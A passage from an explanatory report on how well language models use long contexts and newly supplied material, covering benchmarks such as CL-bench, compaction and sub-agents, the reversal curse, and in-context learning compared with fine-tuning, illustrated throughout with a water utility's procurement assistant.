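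The most telling control dropped the filler tokens from both sums in the attention formula. The model then worked from the same text as in the short version, and the only difference was the greater distance between the evidence and the question. Llama still lost between 20 and 50 points, and Mistral between 8 and 34. Du and colleagues connect this with earlier research on a bias towards certain positions in the text that models acquire in training. If that is right, better training on long inputs should reduce the problem.

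Larger commercial models did much better with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task and Gemini 2.0 at most 4, and Gemini's score in school mathematics rose by 6. Claude's score on the multiple-choice exam fell by 67.6 points to 14.6 per cent. This is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have failed to give its answers in the required form. The Claude results are also doubtful because two different tasks have identical rows of figures and the paper names two different versions of the model. Du and colleagues couldn't check recitation in the commercial models because some refused to recite long passages.

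The model did better when it first copied out the relevant text and then solved the problem in a new context that contained only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original context, this raised Mistral's score in school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The utility's assistant could likewise copy the emergency rule and its conditions out of the manual, then apply them to the pumping station in a new context.

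### Long inputs in 2026 models

Newer models tolerate irrelevant text better, at least when the question is easy. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested models on BABILong, which hides simple facts about people and objects in passages from old books. Arjmandi kept the facts and deleted other text until only a quarter of each prompt remained. GPT-5.5's score rose from 93.3 to 95.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7's from 72.5 to 73.3, differences small enough to be due to chance. Two smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, gained 8 and 10 points.

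Arjmandi takes this to mean that the two stronger models had already reached their ceiling. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.7's average combines very different results on different questions. On questions whose answers depended on two facts, Opus scored 90 per cent without filler and 40 per cent in inputs of 32,000 tokens. Cutting those inputs to a quarter of their length didn't help. Each score comes from only 20 questions, but the results suggest that length still affects a strong model when it has to connect facts.

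Models differ more on longer inputs. In the MRCR v2 test, a long conversation contains several identical requests, usually eight, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Similarly, the utility's assistant might have to find the third of eight nearly identical award letters. The following scores come mostly from the models' developers, via AllThings.How, R&D World, AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* and CodingFleet, a vendor's blog.

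| Model | Shorter input | 1 million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 tokens | 78.3% | AllThings.How |
| GPT-5.5 | | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 65.1% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | | 36.6% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 tokens | 32.2% | AllThings.How |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 tokens | 26.3% | R&D World |

The test has changed over time, so small differences mean little, but the best score is three times the worst even though all of these models accept a million tokens. Effective length doesn't reliably improve with each release. At full length, Opus 4.7 scored less than half of what Opus 4.6 did, although it was better at programming. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

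How much context a model can use depends as much on the task as on the model. CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5's scores at a million tokens as 96 per cent for finding a single planted fact and 45.4 per cent for tracing connections through a large network of links. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, with inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several models did well on the basic versions of its tasks, but scores fell sharply as the questions got harder.

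Putting more text in the window can also fail to help. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests models on questions about the output of scientific simulations. For 37 questions with very long outputs, it raised the amount of text put directly in the context from 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each answered two fewer questions correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered three more correctly. The average input for GPT-5.4 grew from 155,000 to 410,000 tokens.

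### Length and depth of reasoning

Harder questions often need both more text and more steps of reasoning, which makes it difficult to tell why a model fails. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tried to separate the two in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, using a programming language for logical rules. One rule might be that an employee may use a system if the system is approved for that employee and the employee has completed security training. Another rule then defines approval, and so on down to plain facts. The model has to decide whether a given conclusion follows.

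The researchers generated 2,400 problems with chains of up to 22 steps. The longest had a median length of about 62,000 tokens, well within every model's window. In half of the problems, the researchers altered one necessary fact so that the conclusion no longer followed from the rules, which meant guessing would score 50 per cent. All eight models were nearly perfect on the problems with the fewest steps, but most scored close to chance beyond 10 steps. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67 per cent at 20 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until 12 steps and was near 50 per cent at 22.

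As the chains grew longer, most of the models increasingly answered that the conclusion didn't follow. GPT-5.5 often began a proof correctly and then declared that a fact was missing when it was in the context. A procurement assistant that made this mistake would tell the utility that it may not use a procedure even though it meets every condition. Even GPT-5.5's correct answers could rest on wrong reasons. Of the 84 conclusions it rightly rejected at depth 22, it identified the altered fact in only 34.

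In these problems, length and depth are almost perfectly correlated (0.97). The researchers therefore made 50 new sets of rules, each with chains of up to ten steps, and asked both shallow and deep questions about every set. They tested four open models on these questions. The median context was only about 2,600 tokens.

| Depth of the question | Accuracy in a context just long enough | Accuracy in the shared context (about 2,600 tokens) |
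|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% (133 tokens) | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% (351 tokens) | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% (1,329 tokens) | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% (2,543 tokens) | 68.3% |

At depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, the longer context cost nearly 14 points. Within the shared context, moving from depth 0 to depth 10 cost about 17. The researchers fitted a model of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a_m+\beta_L L+\beta_D D$$

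Here $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $a_m$ is a baseline for each language model, and $L$ and $D$ are log length and depth, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The estimates were $\beta_L=-0.54$ and $\beta_D=-0.36$. Increasing log length by one standard deviation therefore cut the odds of a right answer by about 42 per cent, and increasing depth by one standard deviation cut them by about 30 per cent.

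The length effect here probably includes distraction, because when a question is shallow, most of the rules in the shared context are irrelevant to it but look just like the relevant ones. The test therefore isolates length less cleanly than Du and colleagues' test with blank spaces, but it is closer to a real manual. The contexts are also so short that further tests are needed to know whether the result holds at 100,000 tokens.

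An ordinary Prolog interpreter solved even the largest of the 2,400 problems in about half a second. An assistant that can run programs could translate the manual's thresholds and deadlines into code and use the interpreter for long chains of inference. It would still have to judge whether a breakdown was foreseeable.

### Reading more than the window holds

The context window limits how much a model can hold at once, but the model can read much more over a whole task. AllThings.How lists a score of 83.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with 10 million tokens, ten times its context window. The agents in *ArcticSwarm* used an average of more than 20 million tokens per question, including repeated text.

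A model can continue past the limit through compaction. When the context reaches a set length, the model summarizes its work so far, and the software starts a new context with the original task and the summary. Belcak and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks that need many steps, including software repair and customer service. They limited the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most 5 of its 22 tests.

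This is less impressive than it looks, because many of the tasks were short. On a well-known set of software repairs, the median full history was 18,000 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32,000 for Opus 4.5, so the looser limits often made no difference. Belcak and colleagues avoided this problem in a stricter test, where the models had to write a new summary after every action and discard everything else, which kept the median context below 10,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 scored 70.2 per cent on the software repairs, compared with 70.0 with its full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4 to 82.4. Software repair suits this method because the changed code stays on disk and the model can reread it, whereas a summary of a negotiation has to preserve much more.

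Long documents can also stay on disk. Belcak and colleagues saved the input as files and let the models open parts of them with ordinary search commands. They tested this against putting the whole text in context on seven benchmarks, some with inputs of a million tokens. With files, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher, while the change for Opus 4.5 ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40. Some of Opus's gains may reflect its 200,000-token window, which is too small for the longest inputs, but GPT-5.6 Sol also improved with a window of over a million tokens. The amount the models read hardly grew with the length of the document, because most questions depended on only a small part of it.

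Every summary discards something, and a summary of a summary discards more. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses. If its summaries have a fixed maximum length, it must eventually forget some results, and then it can't answer a question about the 500th toss. They propose keeping a full log that the agent can search, and OpenAI's note-taking feature for GPT-6 Astra also keeps one. A full log loses nothing, but the agent needs a cue that the answer is in it. If its summary doesn't mention that the maintenance records show falling output, there is little to prompt the agent to search for them when it reads the emergency rule.

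Helper agents, or sub-agents, can divide the reading. If each helper reads a million tokens and sends the main agent a 2,000-token report, a million-token window can hold 500 reports, covering 500 million tokens. But each report is only 0.2 per cent as long as the text it covers. Problems that span several documents can also be missed. If one helper reads the pump contract and another reads the pipework contract, each may correctly report that nothing is wrong, because neither sees the combined total.

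Repeated retrieval avoids summaries by fetching the original text again whenever the agent needs it. The agent pays for each reading, and it still sees only a window's worth at a time. This makes it expensive to look for unknown connections. Suppose a collection has $N$ tokens and the window holds $W$. To see every combination of $k$ passages together, an agent can cut the collection into blocks of $W/k$ tokens and load every possible set of $k$ blocks, which takes

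$$\binom{kN/W}{k}$$

full windows. For 10 million tokens and a window of 1 million, that is 10 windows for single passages, 190 for pairs and 4,060 for sets of three. (This ignores the space needed for instructions and answers.) At the price of Opus 5.5, reading that much without caching would cost $40, $760 and about $16,000. For pairs and triples the window has become a matter of cost, and for larger combinations the cost soon becomes prohibitive.

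Notes make most of this unnecessary if the agent knows what to write down. To find contracts that the utility should have tendered together, the agent can go through the files once and list each contract's project and price, and the list will easily fit in one context. But if it reads the files before the rule on related contracts, it may not know that the project matters and may record only the prices. It would then have to go through all the files again.

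## Whether a model can apply what it has just read

Even when the right text is in a short context, some uses of it demand more of the assistant than others. From least to most demanding, the four levels of use are repeating a fact from the text, applying a rule to a new case, carrying out a long procedure, and inferring a rule from data when no document states it.

The utility's pump tender could require all four. If an engineer asks when a contract needs an open tender, the assistant only has to repeat a figure, €200,000. Applying a rule requires more than repeating it. Suppose the manual lets bidders correct arithmetic mistakes but not change their prices, and one bidder's total is €9,000 lower than the sum of its items. The assistant has to decide whether raising the total would correct a mistake or change a price.

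Running the tender is a long procedure in which the assistant must publish the notice, send every answer to every bidder, score the bids by the published criteria, tell the losers why they lost, and wait ten days before anyone signs. Missing one step can void the award. For an example of the highest level, suppose the regional water authority has published sixty decisions on funding applications without giving reasons. From these decisions, the assistant might work out that the authority rejects any application with a cost estimate more than two years old.

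Du and colleagues' recitation tests showed that even small models usually manage the lowest rung. The claim that runtime knowledge is shallow is about the three rungs above it.

### A test built on unfamiliar material

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of Tencent and Fudan University, built a benchmark called CL-bench to test whether models can learn from a context and apply what they learn. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that is unlikely to be in models' training data. Some of it is invented, such as the law of a fictional country, including precedents. Some is real material with altered events or definitions, and the rest comes from highly specialised or very recent sources, such as manuals for new products. Each context contains everything a model needs, so a model can't fail because of a bad search.

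The experts also wrote 1,899 tasks, an average of 3.8 per context. About half of them come in sequences where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. To grade the answers, the experts wrote 31,607 rubrics, which are requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't. A task has 16.6 of them on average, and one has 114. If $r_k$ is 1 when an answer meets requirement $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score for a task with $n$ requirements is

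$$y=\prod_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

A single missed requirement therefore makes the score zero.

GPT-5.1 graded all the answers. Two other models agreed with its verdicts more than 90 per cent of the time, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts found more than 90 per cent correct. If these figures count whole tasks, they are weaker evidence of accurate grading than they seem, because most answers fail and a grader that rejected everything would also agree with GPT-5.1 more than 80 per cent of the time.

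Ten leading models of late 2025, all in their reasoning modes, solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1, well below its predecessor, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 tasks, so nearly all its successes depended on what it had read.

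The size of the context window doesn't explain the failures, because the average input was 10,400 tokens and the longest was 65,000. Most models solved 25 to 35 per cent of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10 per cent of those with more than 32,000. Longer contexts may also hold harder material, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even with only a few pages of context, most models failed about two-thirds of the tasks or more.

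| Category | What the model has to do | Average input (tokens) | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Judge a case under invented law, give financial advice | 8,300 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | Use a new game, programming language or technical standard | 12,200 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedures | Follow a manual or run a workflow | 8,500 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
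| Discovery and simulation | Infer laws from data, act in a simulated environment | 16,700 | 11.7% | 18.1% |

These results only partly fit the ladder. Models did no worse on procedures than on rules, and only the category that includes inference from data stands out as harder. Scores can differ more within a category than between categories. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, above its overall score, but only 16.8 per cent of those based on observational records. Most models scored below 11 per cent in simulated environments.

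Two groups of legal tasks resemble the utility's situation. In one, the context is like a reference manual, and the model has to find and apply explicit provisions. All ten models solved more than 29 per cent of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. In the other, the model has to advise on a dispute by identifying the parties, weighing evidence and reasoning from legal principles. Scores on these tasks were much lower, and Qwen 3 Max's dropped by more than 25 points. A procurement assistant would probably be better at applying thresholds and deadlines than at judging whether the utility could have foreseen a breakdown.

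### Ignored, misused or badly formatted

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. One answer can fail for several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Fault | Lowest share of a model's failures | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the context | 55.3% (GPT-5.1) | 66.3% (Doubao 1.6) |
| Misused something in the context | 60.0% (DeepSeek V3.2) | 66.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
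| Wrong format | 33.0% (o3) | 45.8% (Doubao 1.6) |
| Refused to answer | 0.3% (Gemini 3 Pro, Doubao 1.6) | 3.3% (HY 2.0) |

Better models ignored less of the context, but misuse accounted for a similar share of every model's failures. The researchers conclude that even the best models struggle to interpret and apply what they read. Better models fail less often, however, so a similar share of failures means fewer misuses overall. GPT-5.1 misused the context in about 47 per cent of all its answers, and Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, in about 55 per cent.

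In one failed task, the context was the documentation for a fictional drone delivery service. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a function that isn't in the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but the alternative it wrote met only two of the four requirements because it left out the mandatory airspace request and never specified the drone or the destination. It made these omissions even though its explanation mentioned a relevant error code. An assistant that quotes an emergency rule but overlooks the rule's condition would be making much the same mistake.

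In a different kind of failure, GPT-5.2 received measurements of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and had to find the angle at which the electron entered it. It calculated the angle correctly but didn't justify the direction it assumed for the field or state the units of the position variables, so this answer also scored zero.

### Near misses

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, reran GPT-5.1 on CL-bench with medium reasoning effort. It solved 22.6 per cent of the tasks but met 76 per cent of the individual requirements, which suggests that many failures came down to a few missed details.

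If a model meets each of $n$ requirements with probability $q$, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability $q^n$. For $n=16.6$ and $q=0.76$, that is about 1 per cent. GPT-5.1 did much better because its misses were concentrated in some tasks, and it missed nothing in others. The formula still shows how strict the scoring is. An expert who met each requirement 95 per cent of the time would solve only 43 per cent of the tasks. To solve 90 per cent, the expert would have to meet each requirement 99.4 per cent of the time.

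GPT-5.1 failed 281 CL-bench tasks by missing exactly one requirement in each. If the benchmark allowed one miss per task, the model's score would rise to about 37 per cent. *ContextGuard* (2026) similarly argues that a model can reason correctly on CL-bench and still fail because it misses a few scattered requirements.

Three-quarters of these single misses involved what Zhong, Li and colleagues call specifications, which are rules about an answer's form, required checks or order of steps. In one example, the task is to find anomalies in a stream of events. The context prescribes an exact warning label for a missing event number, so a model that spots the gap but omits the label fails. Across the benchmark, at least 55 per cent of requirements test specifications and at least 23 per cent test content. The classifiers disagreed on the rest. About three-quarters of the specifications have no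 hint in the user's question, but nearly all of them can be traced to the context.

Specifications are more than formalities. Requirements about validation checks and edge cases make up 43 per cent of them, and those about tone or role only 1 per cent. The condition that a breakdown must have been unforeseeable could well count as an edge case, and missing it would make the award unlawful. How much a near miss matters depends on what the user wants. A town that has to defend its tender in court needs every required statement, while someone who wants help with rigging a tender can do without the prescribed headings, though a missing step might still matter.

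### Preparing before the answer

If models overlook requirements, better preparation might help. More reasoning alone does little. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its CL-bench score from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Zhong, Li and colleagues tried twelve existing methods that search the context, reorganise it or have the model check its own work. None beat reading the full context by more than one point, and ten scored lower. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 300 tasks, which is too few to rank the methods but enough to show a large improvement.

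They then tested a method of their own, in which the model

1. reads the task and the context and lists everything that a valid answer must do,
2. writes an answer with this list in view,
3. checks the answer against each item on the list,
4. repairs whatever it got wrong.

This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6 to 28.1 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1 to 22.3, and that of the open model Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1 to 19.4. The gain depended on the list's content. The score fell below the starting point with lists taken from other tasks, and general self-criticism with the same amount of computation brought no gain.

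The lists covered 94.4 per cent of the benchmark's specifications, which the model had never seen. Yet its final answers met only 72 to 85 per cent of them, depending on the type, even with its own list in front of it and a round of checking. This is better evidence for the depth claim than the low overall score, because it shows that GPT-5.1 could often find a rule and still not follow it.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, had models study a context before any user asked about it. One copy of the model sets practice tasks on the context and writes grading criteria, another tries to solve the tasks, and a third grades the answers. Further copies look for patterns in the failures and write short notes, called skills, for the solver to use in the next round. These copies also help the task-setter make its tasks harder.

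The practice tasks can become so extreme that the notes stop being useful for ordinary questions. To prevent this, the system saves the hardest failed task and the easiest solved task from each round and tests every version of the notes on both sets. It calculates a success rate for each set as $\rho=(s+1)/(n+1)$, where $s$ is the number of tasks solved out of $n$, and keeps the version with the highest product of the two rates. With these notes in the context, GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent, GPT-5.2's from 18.2 to 21.4, and the older GPT-4.1's from 11.1 to 16.5. The utility could run this kind of study once and reuse the notes until the manual changes.

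Training can also improve a model's ability to apply what it reads. *Context-CoT* (2026) fine-tunes smaller models on worked examples of reasoning about a context. One model's score on CL-bench rose by 3.8 points to 12.9 per cent, and another's rose by 4.5 points to 7.6 per cent. A developer could train a model in this way using only material from permitted subjects. The model might then become better at using a procurement manual, even with no procurement documents in its training data.

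All of these gains are modest, and the best result still leaves more than 70 per cent of the tasks unsolved.

### Everyday records and company handbooks

Two follow-ups use messier material. *CL-bench Life* (2026) replaces orderly documents with conversations, scattered notes and activity records. In one task, the model has to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports on its *CL-bench Life* page that the benchmark has 405 tasks and 5,348 requirements. GPT-5.4 scored 19.3 per cent with the context and 1.7 per cent without it. The other follow-up, *CLBench-V*, adds images, which matter to an assistant that has to read pump drawings. The best of six models scored 0.2847 overall.

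*CL-bench Life* also reports that as models make more attempts at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds soon stops rising, while the chance that all succeed falls steeply. These results suggest that attempts are far from independent, since a model that misreads a context once is likely to misread it again. Ten attempts at a procurement question would therefore be less likely to include a right answer than ten independent ones.

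The models in the original CL-bench test are now several releases old. HANDBOOK.md, a test listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, covers some newer models available in autumn 2026. It measures how well models follow long company policies while using software tools in simulated workplaces. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7, Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1 and Gemini 4 Argon with 36.6. These scores aren't comparable with those on CL-bench, because the tasks differ and models already know from training how companies usually work. Surge AI also sells data and evaluations to AI developers. Still, the task is close to what the utility wants from its assistant, and the highest-scoring model fails almost half the time.

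### Inferring a rule that nobody states

The top rung of the ladder has a test of its own. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In one, the force between particles periodically changes sign. Others have invisible particles or extra dimensions. The force that particle $j$ exerts on particle $i$ has the general form

$$\mathbf{F}_{i\leftarrow j}=F(r_{ij},\mathbf{q}_i,\mathbf{q}_j,t)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{ij}$$

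Here $r_{ij}$ is the distance between the particles, $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{q}_j$ are their charges (the properties that determine how they affect each other), $t$ is time, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{ij}$ gives the direction. The model isn't given $F$ and has to find it by experiment. In each round, it chooses where to place test particles, how fast they move, what charges they have and when to measure them. The simulator returns their paths with random error added.

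When the rounds run out, the model submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes if the program's error on new particles is below a tenth of their normal variation and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanations using criteria that people wrote for each world. The researchers tested eleven models and gave each one five attempts at every world.

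| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 succeeded in one of its 110 attempts and GPT-5.5 in about 24. Because the results changed so much between versions, it is risky to treat any score on this rung as a lasting limit. But with 22 worlds, a few lucky or unlucky ones can shift the results considerably.

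The strongest models consistently failed on worlds with hidden structure, such as several kinds of particle that look alike. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its pass rate stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while Opus 4.7's kept improving up to 16. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. An assistant could make the same mistake with the water authority's decisions. If large projects usually have old estimates, it could predict most rejections from a project's size and never discover the rule about the estimate's age.

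The researchers also tested the models on randomly selected experiments. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments, while the open models performed about the same either way. A model that receives a fixed set of documents can't choose its evidence. The sixty decisions may not include a large project with a recent estimate, and without one nobody can tell the two rules apart.

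These models also know a great deal of real physics, which helps them think of candidate laws, though it sometimes misleads them. They also know the mathematics needed to test each law. GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it didn't consider the right kind of law. A model with no knowledge of public administration would have fewer ideas about why an authority rejects applications, so background knowledge may matter more on this rung than on the lower ones.

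### Would a trained model do better?

Low scores on CL-bench don't show that models would do better if they had learned the same material in training. Nobody trained a model on the fictional country's law and then gave it the same cases, so there is no score from such a model to compare with. The benchmark also has no human score. Dou and colleagues note that the experts who wrote the material would be biased participants, and suggest testing novices who have had time to study it.

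Some of the failures have little to do with where knowledge comes from. If an answer breaks a formatting instruction that applies only to the current task, training on the subject wouldn't have helped, because a trained model would also have to read that instruction in its context.

CL-bench also differs in two ways from the case of a subject that a developer has left out of training. One makes the benchmark harder and the other makes it easier. Contexts with altered facts are harder to use because they contradict what the models learned in training, whereas a model that never learned procurement has less prior learning to conflict with what it reads. But the tested models also learned a lot that is relevant even to invented material, such as what a court, a contract and a precedent are, which helps them with the law of a country that doesn't exist. If a developer removed public institutions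 from the training data, the model might lack these concepts too and do worse than CL-bench results suggest.

An experiment could settle the question by teaching the same material both in training and at runtime. Researchers would invent a procurement code and produce thousands of documents about it: the rules, commentaries, worked cases, award notices and news reports. They would then pretrain two models from scratch on identical data, except that one gets these documents and the other gets the same amount of unrelated text. Both models would be tested on cases that appear in none of the documents, once without a manual for the code and once with it.

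| | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the code | $A$ | $B$ |
| Model not trained on the code | $C$ | $D$ |

The score $C$ shows how much a model can guess. If the depth claim is right, $A$ will be higher than $D$, and the difference will grow on the upper rungs of the ladder. To separate depth from memory, the researchers would ask each model to state the relevant rule and compare only cases in which both models can state it. $B-D$ matters more to someone who has left a subject out of training as a safety measure, because it shows how much the omission still lowers the score when a user attaches the manual. If this difference is close to zero, the omission offers little protection against that user.

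A model trained on thousands of worked cases has an advantage over one that sees only the manual, because the cases teach it how to apply the rules. To make the comparison fair, the researchers should also test the untrained model with the manual and as many worked cases as it can use. They should report the share of requirements met as well as the share of tasks solved, since all-or-nothing scores could hide a difference between models that both often fail.

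In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) have already tested a small version of this design. They gave three open models a few invented comparisons between famous people, once by fine-tuning and once by placing the same sentences in the context, and then asked about conclusions that followed from the comparisons. The models did better when the sentences were in the context. But fine-tuning on ten sentences is a poor substitute for pretraining on a whole subject, and the task requires no judgement about a messy case.

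The full experiment is expensive because it requires pretraining models large enough to apply rules at all. Small models would cost less, but if neither can decide whether a corrected total is a changed price, with or without the manual, we would learn nothing about depth by comparing them.

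## Combining new facts with each other and with older knowledge

Integration means drawing conclusions that no single document contains. The pumping station's total of €360,000 is one, because each contract lists only its own price and the rule on related contracts lists none. The facts behind such a conclusion may all be in the context, all in the weights, or split between the two. For example, the assistant needs both a rule from the manual and a fact from training to object to the flange that only one firm makes.

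Knowledge learned in training often combines badly too.

### Facts that work in one direction

Early evidence of this came from testing whether models could reverse a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama 1 on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", with the name always first. The models then couldn't identify the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and they gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. This failure, the reversal curse, appeared in models of different sizes and families, and more varied training data didn't fix it. Models could answer the reversed question when the statement was in their context.

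*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal test more carefully. A model trained on a fact $A\,R\,B$, where $R$ is a relation, should be able to infer $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. For example, "dogs are mammals" supports "mammals include dogs" but not "mammals are dogs", so a model that rejects the last sentence hasn't failed the test.

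A plausible cause is that feed-forward layers look things up in one direction, from a key to a value. Text that always puts Hawthorne first trains a key for Hawthorne, with the composition as its value, but no key for the composition. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, suspect that the cause is this kind of memory together with training on next-token prediction. Attention avoids this problem because it can match the title in the question with the title in the document and copy the name next to it.

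Models can also fail to recall pretrained facts in reverse. GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33 per cent of the reversed questions, which give the parent and ask for the famous child. Most of these parents probably appear online only in texts about their children. Trade catalogues also present facts in one direction, listing products under their manufacturer. An assistant trained on them might be able to list everything a firm sells but fail to name the firm when one of its flanges appears in a drawing.

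### The same facts, read and trained

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts with placing the training documents in its context. They checked which of several possible statements the model assigned the highest probability. Before it received the facts, the model did about as well as chance.

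For the richest set, the researchers copied a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the meaningful words with nonsense ones. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". They spread these facts over 2,200 short articles in varied styles. They left out the fact that gruds are rony, but it followed from two facts they included, that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony.

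| Test | What the model had to infer | Context compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | A name from a description, after seeing the name first | Nearly perfect, against almost zero |
| Nonsense comparisons | That glon are less dangerous than femp, from the reverse | Smaller but noticeable lead |
| Nonsense syllogisms | What follows from two general statements | Much better |
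| Hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | Facts that the articles imply but don't state | Clear lead |
| Hierarchy, held-out categories | Everything that follows from a category's parent, the only fact given about it | Hardly any lead |

The fine-tuned model scored almost zero for celebrities, while guessing between one right name and three wrong ones would score 25 per cent. It did worse than guessing because it always chose names that had come at the end of sentences in its training data, and the right names never had. The score therefore reflects both a failure to reverse the facts and a strong learned tendency about which names can end a sentence.

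Fine-tuning did better at reversals in the hierarchy, where it beat chance, possibly because related facts helped. A model that has learned that birds include eagles, and also that eagles have wings, can use the wings as further evidence that eagles are birds. Facts about procurement also support one another in this way, unlike facts about unconnected celebrities.

Lampinen and colleagues then used a language model to expand the training data. They prompted it to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole training set as context and prompted it to infer what followed from a particular document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences beat plain fine-tuning throughout, and in many cases it beat giving the model the data in context. The model could evidently learn the missing conclusions through fine-tuning once the training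 data stated them.

For the largest datasets, the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the context, partly because the facts were repetitive and partly because longer inputs caused interference. This could have lowered the in-context score if they dropped a document containing a necessary fact, or raised it by shortening the input. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the model would have combined facts in context from all the documents used for fine-tuning.

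The advantage of context also depended on the model and the material. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in context than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words considerably lowered the larger model's score with context. In another experiment, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Context worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more barely changed the results with context, while the results with fine-tuning kept improving.

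### Newer models

Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a harder test that asked the model to list every valid answer instead of rating given statements. Plain fine-tuning still did poorly. On the questions about celebrities, it failed even with 16 attempts at each question.

They also trained the model to reason in writing about what it had learned in fine-tuning, and rewarded it for correct answers. On syllogisms, this brought its results close to those with all the documents in context. The training also worked on a second hierarchy, which the model knew only from fine-tuning and had not practiced reasoning about. Enlarging the training data for the first hierarchy did not improve results on the second.

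Strict reversals, in which no other fact leads to the answer, remained hard. The model's best method was to propose candidates and test them. To find the free-diver who swam with a mythical Kraken, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a crime writer and many others, and compared each person's description with the question. Each check goes from name to description, the direction the model learned. The method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model recalls the description incorrectly, and it succeeded much less often than reading the facts in context.

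Written reasoning turns knowledge stored in a model's weights into runtime knowledge. Once the model has written down two facts, attention can work on them like any other text in the context. This makes it much easier for current assistants, which usually reason in writing, to combine facts they learned in training, though they still have to recall the right ones first.

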